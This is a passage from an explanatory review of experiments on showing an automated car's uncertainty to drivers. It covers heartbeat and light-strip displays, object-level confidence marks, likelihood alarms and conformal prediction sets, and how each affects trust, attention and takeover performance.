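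Kunze's first experiment helps explain how both could happen. He put 34 people in a simulated Level 3 car for a 20-minute motorway drive and had them search for letters on a tablet. Fog came and went, cutting visibility from about 1,000 metres to 91. Half of the participants also saw a stylised heartbeat in the instrument cluster, which rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog. Near the end, in thick fog and with another car overtaking, the car asked the participants to take over. They had seven seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle.

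Among people with the heartbeat, trust in the car was 43% when they could see about 400 metres, 63% at 700 metres and 77% at 1,000 metres. The other group's trust did not change with the fog, although they could see it just as well through the windscreen. People apparently don't work out that the weather impairs the car's sensors, which is a good reason to tell them. The heartbeat group also knew more about the traffic around them. When Kunze stopped the simulation and asked whether there were other vehicles nearby, 88% answered correctly, compared with 59% of the others.

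After the takeover request, the heartbeat group kept a larger safety margin. Their minimum time to collision, the time the car would have taken to hit the obstacle at its current speed, averaged 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others. They didn't touch the controls significantly sooner, so they probably benefited from already knowing what was around them.

This is roughly the pattern that corrected trust should produce, since trust fell where the car was in difficulty and recovered elsewhere. But Kunze calculated the heart rate directly from the fog, so the display was always right about the conditions, and the only failure came in fog. A production car would have to estimate its own uncertainty. Participants may also have taken the display as a hint about how to answer. Each rise in the heart rate turned the whole instrument cluster red for half a second, and people who have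 just seen that will probably report less trust when an experimenter asks.

The average trust score depends heavily on how much of a test takes place in bad conditions, so the same display can seem to build trust in one experiment and damage it in another. Suppose a display raises trust by 5 points in clear weather, when it signals no doubt, and lowers it by 30 in fog, when it signals a lot. If people give 10% of their ratings in fog, average trust rises by 1.5 points. If they give half of their ratings in fog, it falls by 12.5.

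The designs may also have contributed to the difference. When an on-off symbol is absent, drivers have reason to think the system is coping and to relax until the next warning. A scale with several levels reminds them, even at its lowest reading, that the system can fail. Kunze offers a similar explanation for why his heartbeat display did not raise trust above the other group's level in clear air, and adds that a heartbeat may seem less human than a face.

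Lower trust was the right response to Helldin and co-workers' bars if the car was close to its limits. Their drivers took control sooner, which fits this, but drivers who had become wary of the car everywhere would also have done so. To separate the two, a test needs stretches where the car is reliable and the display shows that it is. Kunze's experiment had such stretches, and there the heartbeat group still solved fewer puzzles and looked at the road and the instruments more than the other group. This is a drawback for someone allowed to look away but would be a benefit for a supervising driver. It also goes against the worry that a calm reading makes people careless, at least over 20 minutes.

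### Light at the edge of vision

The heartbeat's drawback was that people had to look at it. In the last 40 seconds before the takeover request, they looked at the display for 12% of the time, or nearly five seconds. They rated their effort at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 3.7 without the display. Kunze therefore built a version for people to notice without looking at it, using a strip of light above the centre console and vibration motors in the driver's seat.

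Kunze first asked 25 people to judge six ways the light could show four levels of urgency. People told the levels apart most easily when a lit section moved along the strip, but they found this the least logical way to show how capable the system was. They found a colour change from blue to red the most logical and the least annoying. Pulsing light annoyed them most, so Kunze considered it better suited to the most urgent messages. People had more trouble with the two middle levels than with the extremes, which suggests that a display with many fine gradations would convey less than its designer intends.

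Next, 24 people drove through fog with the heartbeat and with the new display. The first two rows of the table cover the periods when the system's uncertainty was highest.

| | Heartbeat | Light and seat vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at the road | 32% | 45% |
| Share of time looking at the display itself | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Smallest time to collision after the takeover request | 2.5 s | 3.5 s |
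| Mental demand, from 1 to 7 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Effort, from 1 to 7 | 5.2 | 3.1 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Trust fell by about 19 percentage points for each step up in uncertainty, and the type of display made no significant difference to this. So people learned as much about when to be careful from the less distracting display. Twenty of the 24 participants preferred it, and one explained that they would notice an increase in light but might miss a change in a number.

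Nobody in this experiment drove without a display, and because the light and the vibration were used together, the results can't show which one helped. Still, this is the best evidence that a signal of doubt can work while drivers keep their eyes on the road, which flickering boxes on a centre screen can't do.

### One level for the whole car or a cause the driver can find

The Ulm group objects that abstract displays, such as a rising heartbeat or a red light, warn drivers to be careful without showing them what to be careful about. Kunze tested a more specific display with 20 people. He compared a single icon that turned red and shook when the system as a whole was unsure with separate icons for steering and speed. He told participants to watch the car's driving, which made them more like supervising drivers than in his other experiments. The car then failed without a takeover request,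 four seconds before it would have hit a vehicle ahead, either at the start of a bend or on a straight road.

The extra detail made no significant difference to how well people took over. On the straight road, the shortest time to collision averaged 2.3 seconds with either display, and in the bend it averaged 1.4 seconds with two icons and 1.2 with one. Ten people preferred two icons, eight preferred one, and two were undecided. Those in favour of two mostly said they understood the system better, while those against found the detail unnecessary. Some feared they would take over only the function with the red icon and, say, steer without braking, but in the driving data this was not more common with two icons.

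A driver who is told that the steering is unsure still doesn't know where on the road the problem is. Yan, Baumann and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial Visualization of Sensor Information for Automated Vehicles*, tested a display that came closer to showing this. They showed people 15-second videos of a car approaching an obstacle on a two-lane country road, and then a screen with three choices: stop, drive round the obstacle, or take over. One version of the screen gave no information about the radar. Another marked the front and rear radar with a tick or a cross. The third added green or red triangles showing the area each radar covered and whether it was working reliably.

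The 15 people whose data Yan and colleagues analysed took 1.8 seconds to choose without radar information, 3.0 with ticks and crosses, and 4.4 with the triangles. With the triangles, they chose to take over more often than with no information, and to drive round the obstacle less often than with either of the other screens. Trust did not differ significantly. At 100 km/h, a car would travel about 70 metres in the extra 2.5 seconds the triangles took, but people at a monitor with a keyboard had little reason to hurry. More takeovers are an improvement only if the car would have handled the obstacle badly, and Yan and colleagues did not score the choices as right or wrong.

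Showing doubt is more useful when it concerns one thing the driver can check. *Critical Assessment of Data Visualization from the Electronic Horizon* (Duschl, 2015) describes an assistant that tells drivers when to slow down, for example because of a lower speed limit ahead. When its information about the limit was uncertain, the assistant showed a question mark, which drivers readily accepted and could resolve by looking for the sign. In another of Duschl's experiments, the assistant failed to show a situation that called for slowing down, and drivers could react late as a result. A question mark would not have helped them, because the system had no indication that anything was missing.

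A windscreen display using the same idea would show a measure of confidence beside each detected object, such as the bar or percentage that Peintner and co-workers studied in 2022. A driver could then see that the system's confidence is lower for the cyclist than for the van. Kunze, who also worked on windscreen displays of uncertainty, asked 46 people to put 11 kinds of visual change in order from low to high uncertainty. Changes in colour and pulsing speed were the easiest to order without instructions. This result helps a designer choose a mark, but it is weak evidence of whether drivers would use one, because the participants weren't driving.

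The right design probably depends on the cause of the doubt. Fog, darkness or a dirty lens affects everything the camera detects, so one level of doubt for the whole car describes the problem well. An uncertain label affects one object, so a mark on that object shows the driver where to look. The screen can't mark a pedestrian the system has missed, but if darkness caused the miss, a general level of doubt could still warn the driver.

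### Showing what matters without showing doubt

To show doubt only where it matters, a car needs some measure of importance. In a 2021 study of critical situations, Colley and colleagues tried four ways of displaying importance. Twenty people wearing virtual-reality headsets rode in a driverless car through a city where a child, a blind person and a dog crossed the road unexpectedly. In three of the designs, a cue appeared when the car was 17 metres away: a warning in a head-up display, a turquoise circle around the person or animal, or a strip of light pointing towards them. The fourth added constant colouring of objects in red, orange or yellow, according to the priority the car gave them.

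All four designs raised trust, from 3.8 with no display to between 5.4 and 5.7, with no significant differences among them. People also became more willing to leave the car in control, with scores rising from 3.3 to between 4.7 and 5.2 out of 7. The constant colouring was the most mentally demanding, scoring 6.8 on a 20-point workload scale, compared with 3.5 to 5.4 for the other conditions. Among the four designs, people ranked the head-up warning first and the colouring last. This gives some support to the idea of alerting people only when something matters, although the designs differed in other ways.

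But the displays showed which objects were important but not how sure the car was of them, and they raised trust in a car that detected every child, blind person and dog. Some participants also rated the car's speed control higher with the display, although the car drove identically each time. If a display made a supervising driver more willing to leave a less reliable car in control, the driver would be worse off.

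A designer could combine importance and doubt by marking only objects that are near the car's path and that the system classifies with low confidence. The mark would be closer to a warning than to a picture of the software's state, and it would have the same base-rate problem as any warning about rare events.

### Warnings in more than one strength

A likelihood alarm warns at two or more strengths, depending on how probable the danger is, whereas an ordinary alarm reports only whether a score is above one threshold.

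| Signal | Someone steps out | Nobody steps out | Share of signals that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | 18 | 82 | 18% |
| Likelihood alarm, strong | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Likelihood alarm, weak | 6 | 74 | 7.5% |
| No alarm in either system | 2 | 898 | – |

These figures are invented, but they show how a likelihood alarm helps. Both systems warn at the same 100 crossings. With the ordinary alarm, the driver has to respond to all 100 warnings in the same way, although only 18 are real. With the likelihood alarm, the driver can brake early for the 20 strong warnings, more than half of which are real, and look harder at the kerb for the 80 weak ones.

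A driver who stops responding to weak warnings, as people often do with signals that rarely matter, will get help at only 12 of the 20 dangerous crossings. A driver who kept responding to the ordinary alarm would get help at 18. Weak warnings should therefore be unobtrusive, such as a change of colour, and Kunze's result on pulsing light suggests using movement only for strong ones. Neither system helps at the two crossings where the software gives no warning.

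A strong warning is also justified only if the detector's scores are well calibrated, and they often aren't. If the weather changes and dangers start to appear among the weak warnings, the driver will keep taking those warnings lightly.

### Sets of labels with a stated error rate

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers, with a stated limit on how often the set leaves out the correct one. It uses the model's performance on examples with known answers, so the scores don't need to be well calibrated.

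Suppose an engineer wants the set to leave out the true label at most 20% of the time. The engineer takes nine objects that the model did not train on, and notes the score that it gave to the true label of each:

0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40, 0.15

The engineer then finds the cut-off's position in the list by adding one to the number of examples and multiplying by the required share of correct sets, which gives 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth score down the list is 0.40, so from then on the set includes every label that scores at least 0.40.

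An object's set contains every label that scores at least 0.40. If the parked van scores 0.55 for "truck" and 0.42 for "bus", its set is {truck, bus}. A cyclist who scores 0.88 for "cyclist" and 0.09 for "person" gets {cyclist}, and an object at the kerb that scores 0.48 for "person" and 0.45 for "bin" gets {person, bin}. A screen could use the size and contents of each set to decide what to show. It could draw the cyclist normally, leave out the doubt about the van's label because that doubt is harmless, and mark the object at the kerb as possibly a person. If the set is empty, the screen could show an unknown object.

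A driver can act on "person or bin" more easily than on a score of 0.48. The statement also has an error rate with a definite meaning, which most uncertainty displays lack. But an error rate of one in five is far too high for a road. To reach one in 100, the engineer needs at least 99 examples, and the cut-off will usually be much lower, so the sets of possible labels will grow. A set such as {person, bin, post, cyclist} shows the doubt accurately but gives the driver little help.

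The error rate is also an average. If a third of the objects appear at dusk, and the sets leave out the true label for 40% of those and 10% of the daytime objects, the average is still 20%. An engineer can set a separate cut-off for each lighting condition, but then needs examples from each, and the car has to recognise which condition it is in.

The limit holds only if the car meets objects like those in the examples. With Taylor and colleagues' clear-day threshold, for example, the detector missed more objects than intended at night.

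The method in the example also starts from a detected object, so it cannot produce a set for a person the detector has not found. Engineers can set the detection threshold to limit the share of people missed, but the detector may then return far too many false boxes for a screen, as Taylor and colleagues found at night. Before a night drive, the screen could instead tell the driver roughly how many pedestrians in 100 the car fails to detect after dark. That would give the driver a sound reason to watch every kerb, but it would not show where an undetected pedestrian is standing.
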